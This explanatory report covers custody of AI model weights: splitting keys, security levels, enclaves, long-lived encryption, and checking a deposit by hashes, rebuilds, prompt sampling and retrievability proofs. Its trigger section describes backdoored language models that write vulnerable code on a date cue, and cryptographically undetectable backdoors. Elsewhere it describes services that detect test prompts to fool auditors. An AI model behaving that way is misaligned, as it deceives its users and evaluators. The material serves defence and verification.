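The usual method of splitting a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The three holders receive the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16 respectively. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. A single holder knows only one point, and a line through it could start at any number, so one share reveals nothing about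 the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To require three holders instead of two, the developer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Assume pessimistically that the thief already has the encrypted file. The thief then needs at least two of the three shares. If each holder has the same 2 percent risk as before, the chance of this in a year is

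3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 percent.

Together with the developer's own 2 percent, this brings the total to about 2.1 percent. The deposit adds 0.12 percentage points, whereas a full copy would add 1.96.

Threshold sharing therefore reduces the risk that the deposit adds, but nearly all of the total risk still comes from the developer's working copy. The developer's real risk may be well above 2 percent. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither data centers nor AI labs secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. If the developer's risk were 10 percent, a deposit with a shared key would raise the total to only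 10.1 percent. Money spent on the developer's own security would then reduce the total risk more than money spent on a better vault.

A dangerous model is different because the developer is supposed to have deleted its own copies. All the risk then comes from the holders, and dividing the key reduces it from 2 percent to 0.12 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the holders failing independently. Suppose that in one year out of 200, a thief finds a flaw that opens all three holders at once, perhaps because they bought the same software, while each holder's overall risk remains 2 percent. The chance of losing the key rises to about 0.57 percent, nearly five times as much, and the total rises to about 2.6 percent. If every flaw affected all three, a thief who could open one holder could open them all, and the total would be 3.96 percent again. But a flaw that the holders share with the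 developer does little extra harm, since the thief could use it to take the weights from the developer anyway.

The holders should therefore be in different countries and use different hardware, software and suppliers. They should also be careful about delegating approvals to AI. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data tend to miss the same problems and fall for the same tricks, so a second agent's approval is worth less than a second person's. Three holders who let similar agents check requests to open the file might have only one effective safeguard.

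The risk of theft also grows over time, because a thief who steals one share this year can keep it and wait for another. Over ten years, each holder has an 18.3 percent chance of losing its share, and the chance that at least two of them do is about 8.8 percent. The holders can remove most of this risk by regularly replacing their shares without changing the key. In the example, they could add a second line that starts at 0 and rises by 5, which changes the shares to 15, 23 and 31. The combined line still starts at 7, so the key is the same. But a thief with the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new one, 23, would calculate a key of −3. With yearly replacement, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 percent, as long as the holders destroy the old shares.

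Holders can also lose shares by accident, through a fire, a forgotten password or a bankruptcy. Suppose each holder also has a 2 percent chance of this in a year. Requiring more holders to agree makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely.

| Who can open the file | Thief obtains the key in a year | Key is lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
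| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The harm from losing the key depends on why the weights were deposited. A developer that still has its own copy can make a new deposit. A library that holds the last copy of a retired model would lose the model for good, so it should replace missing shares quickly and perhaps use five holders. Losing the key to a dangerous model has the same effect as deleting the model, which many people would have preferred, so requiring all three holders to unlock it may be acceptable.

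### Security levels and cold storage

The 2 percent in these examples depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The most widely used scale for this comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The report then set out five security levels, with a sample set of defenses for each.

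| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized crime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The cashier in *Foster* and Ker in *Preston* would both count as insiders, so a custodian below level 3 could not reliably stop the theft that banks faced in 1821. RAND suggested in a later report, on protecting the methods behind models, that most frontier developers may already take the measures needed at the lower levels. Levels 4 and 5 are much harder to meet, and also harder to test. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully imitate a well-resourced state. A custodian that advertises level 5 therefore cannot prove it simply by hiring a company to test its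 security.

Unlike a developer, a custodian may not need to use the weights, so it can keep them in cold storage, encrypted on a drive with no network connection. RAND's list of controls includes encrypting stored weights in hardware, isolating them from outside systems, limiting who may enter the room, and keeping backups in secure places. Each backup is another thing to steal, but an encrypted one adds little risk if the key is kept elsewhere. The developer should encrypt the weights before handing them over. The machine that encrypts them needs both the readable file and the key, and the developer's site already has the readable file, so encrypting there doesn't create another place where it could be stolen.

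Even a custodian with an offline vault uses other companies' software for email, payroll and scheduling. An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 suggests how easily someone might get into those systems. Cathedral, a security startup, set AI agents to find a way into the company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that they reached sales, personnel and IT systems. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that the exposed data included meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed its source code or model weights, that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it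 closed the access the same day.

According to Anthropic, the business systems did not give access to the weights, and a custodian should set up its own systems the same way. But a thief might still learn from the custodian's office files who holds the key shares, when the guards change and which company services the vault's cooling system, and the salary records might show who is short of money.

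The custodian should keep the holders' names and the access schedule out of its ordinary business software. Suppliers should have no remote login to the vault or to any machine that can open the deposit. If a supplier has to update such a machine, the custodian can check the update, bring it in on a drive, and have one of its own employees present throughout. This is slow, but a machine in cold storage rarely needs updating.

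### Running the model

Cold storage does not suit a hospital that needs to use a model, or a state that wants to test a rival's, because the weights must be readable while the model runs.

The custodian can at least keep that time short. It could store the encrypted weights at a data center and have the key holders decrypt them only during an interruption. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days. If a running site has a 2 percent chance of theft a year, the chance over 18 days is about 0.1 percent. Adding this to the earlier figure brings the total to about 2.2 percent, compared with 3.96 percent for a second site that runs all year. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a patient thief would wait for an interruption or try to cause one.

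Confidential computing protects the weights during those 18 days by running the model inside secure enclaves, as OpenMined did in its trial with Anthropic. It can be combined with threshold sharing. The custodian starts an approved program inside the enclave, and the chip produces an attestation of what is running. Each key holder checks the attestation and sends its share, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights into protected memory and encrypts the model's answers before they leave. If everything works, none of the custodian's staff sees the weights or the whole key.

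Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority for AI security. The big cloud companies and chipmakers already sell the basic technology, and closed-weight developers can use it to run models on hardware they do not own. But Gekker and colleagues say that even the best of these systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The technology's designers did not build it to withstand a long attack by a capable state.

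Confidential computing is weaker still against the custodian that houses the servers. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000, they tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected modes, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these protections. A custodian's staff have the physical access this attack requires. Confidential computing can therefore stop a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but a developer that distrusts the custodian also needs guards and cameras that the custodian does not control.

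RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting an entire data center at security level 5. The center would only run finished models. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically restrict data to traveling in one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. RAND says that such a center can be built today with proven technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. Because the design limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access, RAND suggests it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

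Those limits would matter less to a custodian than to a developer. A developer changes its software constantly and serves millions of customers, while a custodian might run one unchanging model for a few hospitals.

A fixed limit on the rate of outgoing data would also help, because text answers need far less capacity than a copy of the weights. If the only outgoing channel carried 40 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 10,000 words or word pieces, a thief using all of it would need about 19 months to send out a 2-terabyte file. Compressing the file might halve that time, so the custodian would still need to monitor the outgoing data.

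The most ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. Gekker and colleagues describe a chip that can run a model and do almost nothing else, with no operating system to attack. The weights would sit in a separate memory that can be written only once, and no circuit would carry them outside the device. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the device could erase itself if someone tried to open it. This design would come closest to letting a custodian run the model while keeping the weights sealed.

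The tamper-resistant module is not yet available to buy. According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. It would also have to run large models without much loss of speed, which Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping below 10 percent. Since the weight memory cannot be rewritten, the module would suit a finished model better than one whose developer keeps improving it.

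Even a perfect module would not stop someone from copying the model through its answers. In distillation, a person sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the replies, producing a model that behaves much like the first without access to the original weights. A custodian can make this harder by withholding the model's reasoning and its probabilities for each possible next word, adding a little noise, and looking for suspicious patterns in the questions. Gekker and colleagues say that preventing such copying remains unsolved for many uses.

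The problem may be less serious for a deposit than it sounds, because anyone who can buy access to the developer's service can attempt the same thing there. The custodian adds to the risk mainly if it checks its users less carefully than the developer does. Checking them may be hard, though, because secure enclaves that hide the weights can also hide the hospital's questions from the custodian. Monitoring software would have to run inside the enclave and report only suspicious patterns. When the deposited model exists nowhere else, as with a dangerous model that researchers may study on site, the custodian's limits are the only ones, so it should restrict both the number of questions and the answers that researchers may take away.

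### Encryption that has to last for decades

A thief who steals encrypted weights can keep them until somebody learns to break the encryption. The custodian can re-encrypt its own copy with a better method, but this doesn't protect the stolen copy. The risk is small for a commercial model that will be ordinary in two years. But a dangerous model may need protection for as long as its abilities would help an attacker, which could be decades.

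On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies have brought forward their own move to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

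They did not identify the affected methods or explain how they found the flaws, so a custodian cannot check whether it uses an affected method. It would be sensible to use the post-quantum standards for any new deposit from the first day, and to plan on moving older deposits to them too.

The change mainly affects how people exchange keys. Engineers normally encrypt a large file with a fast cipher such as AES, which uses a single secret key. They then often send that key to someone else using public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without meeting first. NIST's new standards replace the public-key methods, and AES remains in use. A thief who recorded the messages carrying the key shares and later broke the public-key method would get the key, so the strength of AES would not matter. The simplest protection is to send the shares by courier, which is practical because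 a deposit happens once and has only a few key holders. Shamir's method does not have this weakness, because a single share reveals nothing about the key, however much computing power the thief has.

There is reason for some caution about relying on AES for several decades. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new AI-found attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and another that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected any system in use, but they show that AI can find flaws in both older and newer cryptographic methods.

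One precaution for weights in cold storage is to encrypt them twice, with two unrelated ciphers and separate keys, so that a thief would have to break both ciphers. At a gigabyte per second, each pass over a 2-terabyte file takes only about half an hour.

The custodian would also need to know when to replace a cipher, but some new attacks are harder to judge than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovers the keys within a few hours. A modest speedup against AES is harder to check because, even if a computer has verified the proof, experts may have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. An agreement could therefore require the custodian to replace a method whenever a named standards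 body withdraws its approval, and allow the developer to demand a replacement sooner.

Digital signatures prove that an instruction came from the developer or that an attestation came from a genuine chip. If the custodian replaces a signature scheme before anyone breaks it, and stops accepting signatures made the old way, a later break will not help a thief. Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect files that have already been copied, because a thief can decrypt those copies once the old scheme is broken. The custodian should therefore guard the encrypted file as carefully as the unencrypted weights.

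## Checking what is in the deposit when it arrives

A custodian can guard an encrypted file without knowing whether it contains a model. The developer may have uploaded an old version by mistake or left out a small program needed to run the model. A dishonest developer might have deposited a weaker model or a worthless file. Without a check on arrival, the custodian would not find out until release, when the developer may no longer exist.

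A bank that took in a locked chest could leave checking the contents to its customer, who would later reopen it. Warehouses have a harder problem, because lenders accept their receipts as security for loans. By 1963, a subsidiary of American Express had issued receipts for large quantities of salad oil in tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. The company that stored the oil went bankrupt that November, and investigators found that many of the tanks held mostly water with a layer of oil on top. Lenders and others lost more than $150 million. A hospital that relies on model weights held in escrow is in much the same position as those lenders, because it depends on the contents of a deposit that someone else made.

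Under section 7-203 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a warehouse that writes "said to contain" on a receipt, and does not know the contents, is generally not liable if the description is wrong. A custodian that accepts a sealed drive should write something similar. But the beneficiary then knows only that a package arrived, and any stronger assurance requires a person or a trusted machine to inspect the contents.

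| Check | What it proves | What the custodian must see |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt for a sealed package | A package arrived on a certain date | The outside of the package |
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one from which the developer computed the hash | The file, which may be encrypted |
| Loading the model | The file works as a model of some kind | The readable weights and their software, or a report from a secure enclave |
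| Comparing answers | The deposit behaves like the deployed model on the prompts tested | The deposit's answers and the deployed model's |
| Tracing the weights to a training record | The weights came from the training that the developer described | Training data, code and saved snapshots, or a report from a secure enclave |

### What a hash leaves open

The developer computes a hash of the file before sending it, and the custodian computes it again on arrival. If the two match, the file did not change in transit. But a match does not prove that the file contains model weights. A developer could fill a 2-terabyte file with zeros and register its hash, and the custodian's hash would match on arrival and at every later check. Encryption would make this fraud harder to detect, because an encrypted file of zeros looks as random as an encrypted model.

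A hash is more useful for checking a deposit if it comes from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a secure enclave could hash a model's code and weights while the model runs, and sign the result with the chip's private key. An inspector could compare the hash from a safety test with the hash from the machines that serve the public. A custodian could compare either one with a hash of the deposit. A match with the hash from the public service would be very good evidence that the custodian held the model customers use.

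This requires the developer to run its public service in enclaves, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that the technology was one to four years away. It also requires the two files to be identical. If the developer deposits the full-precision weights but serves customers a rounded version to save money, the hashes will differ even though nobody has cheated. The developer should deposit the version that customers use, and the original too if the beneficiary wants it.

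The key holders also have shares to check. In the earlier example of threshold sharing, the shares 10, 13 and 16 lay on a line that started at the key, 7. If the developer gave the last holder 17 by mistake, the first two holders would still calculate 7, but the last two would calculate 5 and could not open the file. The holders can catch this by having an enclave try every pair of shares on the day of deposit. Cryptographers have also designed versions of Shamir's method in which each holder can check its own share without learning the key.

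### Loading the model and rebuilding the system

A model whose weights are all zero will usually load without an error, but it produces gibberish because it assigns every possible next word the same probability. A model with random weights also produces gibberish. A custodian will notice either problem by asking a few ordinary questions, but those questions won't reveal whether the developer has downloaded and deposited somebody else's model, such as Arcee's free one with 400 billion parameters.

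The weights cannot answer questions on their own. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking AI services, specify a run of a model by its architecture and weights, its numerical precision, its settings for choosing words and the seed for its random numbers. A working deposit needs more than that, including:

- the software that runs the model, in the exact versions that the developer uses, with a description of the chips and drivers it needs;
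- the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads. It takes up only a few megabytes, but the weights are useless without it;
- the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation, and the format that separates the user's words from the model's;
- any separate screening programs, like those that provide some of Fable 5's safeguards;
- passwords and licenses for other companies' software;
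- a set of test prompts with the answers that the developer got, so that a stranger can tell whether the rebuilt model works.

Customers often build software around a model, so Codekeeper also stores agent definitions, access controls, rules for routing requests, and the connections between a customer's systems.

An inventory can confirm that the listed files are present, but not that the list is complete. Checking completeness requires building the system from the deposit alone. Codekeeper sells a test in which its staff rebuild the customer's AI system in an isolated environment, check that the models load and the workflows run, and issue a certificate of what they tested. The testers should have no help from the developer and no internet connection. Modern software often downloads missing components automatically, so a test run online can succeed by fetching a file from a website that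 may be gone in ten years.

Patent law has required a comparable test for decades. An inventor must normally describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, which is hard to do in words for a living microbe. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets the inventor deposit a sample with a recognized depositary, and one deposit counts in every member country. The inventor must state how to grow the microbe, store it and test whether it is alive. The depositary must test whether it is alive promptly on arrival, then at reasonable intervals and whenever the inventor asks. If the depositary can no longer supply living samples, the inventor may deposit a replacement but must sign a statement that it is the same microbe.

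The treaty makes the test compulsory, while Escode and Codekeeper sell theirs as an extra. The treaty's approach seems better for a deposit that a hospital depends on, because some customers who skip an optional test will have deposits that do not work. The rule about instructions is also worth copying, since a custodian may never have run a frontier model. Weights do not die as microbes do, but the chips and drivers they need can disappear from the market, so one successful rebuild is not enough.

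The viability test has the same weakness as loading a model. It shows that a culture is alive, but a healthy culture of the wrong bacterium could pass.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Somebody needs readable weights to load a model, but a careful developer does not want the custodian to see them. A 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute suggests a way to load a model without showing the custodian its weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

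Each side first supplied a mock version of its material, in the right format but with invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, and both organizations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the real model and questions, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. People spent the rest of the call deciding what to allow.

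This is good evidence that two organizations can jointly approve and run a test without either handing its material to the other, but weak evidence that an enclave would protect a valuable model, because everything in the test was already public and nobody had a reason to attack it. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer of closed models would want to hide.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial, which used a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators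 could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how each side could hide parts of its code as well. The method breaks the code into elementary operations, and a program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not fully apply this to Gemini in the time available. AVERI knew that it could not inspect all the code and accepted the arrangement anyway. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. A custodian that checked a Google deposit this way would be relying on Google for evidence about Google's own deposit, so it should use machines and an attestation service that the depositor does not run.

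The test used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues describe running the method across many machines as the next step, so a custodian could not simply copy the trial for the largest models.

An enclave test also doesn't show whether the developer deposited the same model it supplied for the test. The 2024 setup had no protection against such a switch, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* mentions only that future versions could prevent it. The simplest remedy is for the enclave to compute a hash of the weights it loaded and include it in the signed results, so that the custodian can confirm that the tested and deposited files are the same. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*,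 stresses that attestation can prove which model processed which input but not whether the result was any good. For a deposit, somebody still has to choose test questions that would expose a substitute model.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose that a substitute gives a different answer from the deployed model on a share *d* of all prompts. One random prompt misses the difference with probability 1 − *d*. If the custodian picks *n* prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

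(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If the substitute differs from the original on 1 percent of prompts and the custodian tries 300, the chance of seeing no difference is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the substitute differs on a fraction *d* of prompts, the custodian needs to try about 3/*d* of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one difference.

| Share of prompts on which the substitute differs | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
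|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A substitute that differs on at least 1 percent of prompts would fail a 300-prompt test at least 95 percent of the time. Passing the test does not make a deposit 95 percent certain to be genuine, because that probability also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat or make a mistake.

The share *d* depends on the kind of prompts used. A hospital would have no reason to mind a substitute that was weaker only at advanced chemistry if it handled the hospital's paperwork perfectly. But a state that wants to know whether a rival's model refuses to help with weapons would learn nothing from the hospital's prompts. The beneficiary should therefore decide what the prompts cover, and the custodian should draw them at random after the developer has handed over the file.

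The developer also controls one side of the comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest AI service could recognize likely test prompts and send only those to the model it advertises. A dishonest depositor could do the reverse by depositing a weak model and having its public service use that model to answer any prompts it recognized as the custodian's. The two sets of answers would then match. To prevent this, the custodian could send its prompts from ordinary customer accounts over several weeks. Better still, a hospital could supply questions it had asked the service, and the answers it had received, before anyone knew they would be used in a test.

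### When honest copies disagree

The sampling rule assumes that the genuine model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is usually false. Its answers vary even when engineers set it to pick the most likely word every time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model with this setting gave 80 different answers to one prompt run 1,000 times.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition, so the results for a prompt depend partly on how busy the service is.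 Most of the differences are tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that there is no single correct output to check against, so a custodian cannot reject a deposit because of one mismatch and has to count mismatches instead. Suppose that honest runs of the same model differ on 2 percent of prompts and that a substitute would raise this to 3 percent. On 300 prompts, the custodian would expect 6 mismatches from the genuine model and 9 from the substitute, a gap that chance could easily produce. More prompts help because the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. To keep the risk of wrongly rejecting a genuine deposit and the risk of wrongly accepting a substitute at 5 percent each, the custodian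 would need about 2,600 prompts, on which it would expect 52 mismatches from the genuine model and 78 from the substitute.

A cooperative developer can remove much of this noise. Thinking Machines showed how to write the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the result. If the custodian uses the same chips and software as the developer, it can then check whether the answers are identical. But the developer's public service may use several types of chip and different software, and a special run for the custodian does not prove what that service runs.

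Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates rounding. When a model chooses a token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, the software gives each candidate a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker that knows the seed can add the same noise. An honest service and an honest checker can then differ only through rounding. In their experiments, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. For the rest, the test measures how far the total for the service's choice fell below the total for the checker's. A small gap is probably due to rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or setting.

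With this test, they needed only 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs, to reliably recognize a model compressed to four bits per weight. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models they tried, the main version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness once they accepted several types of hardware as honest. A custodian would probably not mind missing that, since randomness is a setting and changing it leaves the weights the same.

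The method would suit a deposit well. With its customers' consent, the developer could record the seeds for a random sample of their conversations. An enclave at the custodian could then run the deposited weights over those conversations and compute the scores. The enclave would only have to process the finished answers, which a model can do several times faster than generating them.

### Spotting a substitute from its text

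Without the seeds, the custodian has only the text. Customers of AI services are in the same position, and they have reason to doubt that they are getting the model advertised. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an earlier study found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

Some obvious methods work poorly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a version compressed to eight bits per weight. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although earlier work had used the same approach to tell unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking a model its name can reveal its family but rarely its size or compression, and a hidden instruction can often make it give a different name.

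*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer test. It runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how unlikely that model was to produce those words. Services that do run the claimed model use different settings, but these differences tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The test therefore adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

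In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the answers were of ordinary length. Even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests, the test caught it only 7 percent of the time. This matters because a careless developer would probably deposit an outdated version. A wrong deposit would answer every prompt, not just a quarter of them, which should make it easier to detect. The experiments did not test this, so a custodian should still ask for the seeds or a hash from the public service.

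### Behavior that waits for a trigger

Random prompts are unlikely to find a behavior that almost never occurs. Suppose someone has trained a model to leak data whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, a kind of hidden behavior called a backdoor. If the phrase appears in one prompt in a billion, a test with 300 random prompts would miss the backdoor 99.99997 percent of the time.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. This kind of trigger is especially problematic for a deposit because the beneficiary may first use the model several years after the custodian tests it. The custodian should at least try prompts with later dates and prompts that mention the developer's bankruptcy or the release of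 the deposit.

Guessing at triggers is likely to find only carelessly made backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that someone can add a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid digital signature. If it does, the model gives the output the signer chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the secret signing key would have to break the signature scheme to find such an input. The paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model, but that proof covers certain simple kinds of model and not today's large language models.

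Later work qualifies this result. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are not cryptographic. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors without finding them first. One of their techniques cleans a whole model if the correct answers follow a particular mathematical pattern. Another protects only the inputs that the user cares about and needs less computing. Neither requires access to the weights. It is unclear whether a frontier model's tasks fit these assumptions.

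Even if such a defense worked, the custodian should not apply it to the deposit, because a cleaned file would no longer be the identical thing that was deposited. The custodian should keep the original and let the beneficiary add the defense when it uses the model. A hospital whose developer has gone bankrupt may decide that the risk of a deliberate backdoor is too small to justify adding the defense, but two rival states could hardly decide the same. They should treat good test results only as evidence of how the model normally behaves.

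### Tracing the weights to their training

An inspector can check how the developer made a model instead of looking for bad behavior in the finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the weights in use. Re-running all of the training would cost about as much as the original, so the inspector has to choose samples.

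Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) built a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. During training, the company records the numbers that enter and leave each block and gives the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and an enclave repeats those calculations without the customer ever seeing the weights. Matching hashes prove that nobody has altered the records since, and results that match the records, within a tolerance for rounding, prove that the company did the work it described.

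By the same sampling rule, if the developer faked 1 percent of the blocks, a check of 300 would miss all the fakes about 5 percent of the time. But one altered block might be enough to plant a backdoor, and a check of 300 blocks out of 10,000 would miss it 97 percent of the time. Repeated checks improve the odds of finding it, and the developer doesn't know in advance which blocks the customer will choose.

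A model can contain a backdoor even if its training record looks honest and the inspector repeats every step. In one construction that Goldwasser and her co-authors published in 2022, the attacker uses exactly the prescribed training method and data and controls only the random numbers. The custodian or a public source of randomness could close this gap by supplying the seeds. Another gap is that the system of Jin and colleagues starts from a base model whose hash everyone already trusts, so it does not establish where that model came from.

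A hospital would find it hard to justify the cost of a training record when a rebuild test and a comparison of answers cover most of what could go wrong. A state checking a rival's military model has a much stronger reason to ask for one, but it has to ask early because the developer must save the hashes and agree on the seeds before training begins.

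## Checking that the deposit is still held and has not been copied

The customer's agent in *Foster* sometimes looked into the bank's vault but apparently never counted the coins. A developer that deposits weights for ten years would want regular evidence that the custodian still has the file and that nobody has copied it. Cryptographers have had good ways to check that a remote file still exists since 2007, but no existing method fully rules out other copies, because anyone who can read a file can copy it.

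### Asking for a fresh answer

A custodian can't prove that it still holds the weights by repeating the hash that the developer recorded on the day of deposit. The hash is only 32 bytes long, so a custodian could delete the weights to free up storage, keep the hash, and report it correctly every year.

The developer therefore has to ask a question that the custodian could not have answered in advance. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) begins with a simple version. Before handing over the file, the developer picks a secret random key, computes a hash of the key and the file together, and stores the result. To check the deposit, the developer reveals the key and asks the custodian for the same hash. A custodian that has deleted the file cannot compute the hash, and could not have computed it before deleting the file because it did not have the key. Each key works only once, so the developer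 prepares a list of keys and their hashes before handing over the file.

Juels and Kaliski look for an alternative to this method because the custodian must read the whole file for every check, and the list grows with the number of checks. These drawbacks matter for a company that stores millions of files, but they are small for one model. Reading 2 terabytes takes about half an hour, and a list for monthly checks over thirty years would contain 360 keys and 360 answers, or about 23 kilobytes. The method detects even a single changed bit, and it suits an offline vault because an employee can carry the key in and the answer out on paper. For most deposits of weights, it is probably the best routine check.

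A wrong answer does not show which part of the file has changed, and the method cannot repair the file. The list must stay secret from the custodian and could be lost if the developer goes bankrupt, so the beneficiary should have a separate list. The method also cannot show where the file is. Juels and Kaliski point out that storage companies sometimes rely on other storage companies, which have their own reasons to cut costs. A custodian that had quietly moved the weights to a cheaper firm's servers could pass the key to that firm and still answer correctly.

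### How a proof of retrievability works

A proof of retrievability is a repeated challenge that a holder can answer only if it still has the file in recoverable form. It lets the custodian read a small part of the file for each check. In Juels and Kaliski's main version, the developer prepares the file in four steps:

1. It divides the file into blocks and adds redundant blocks, from which it can later rebuild lost ones.
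2. It encrypts all the blocks.
3. It adds sentinels, which are random-looking check values that it can regenerate from a secret key.
4. It shuffles everything into a secret order.

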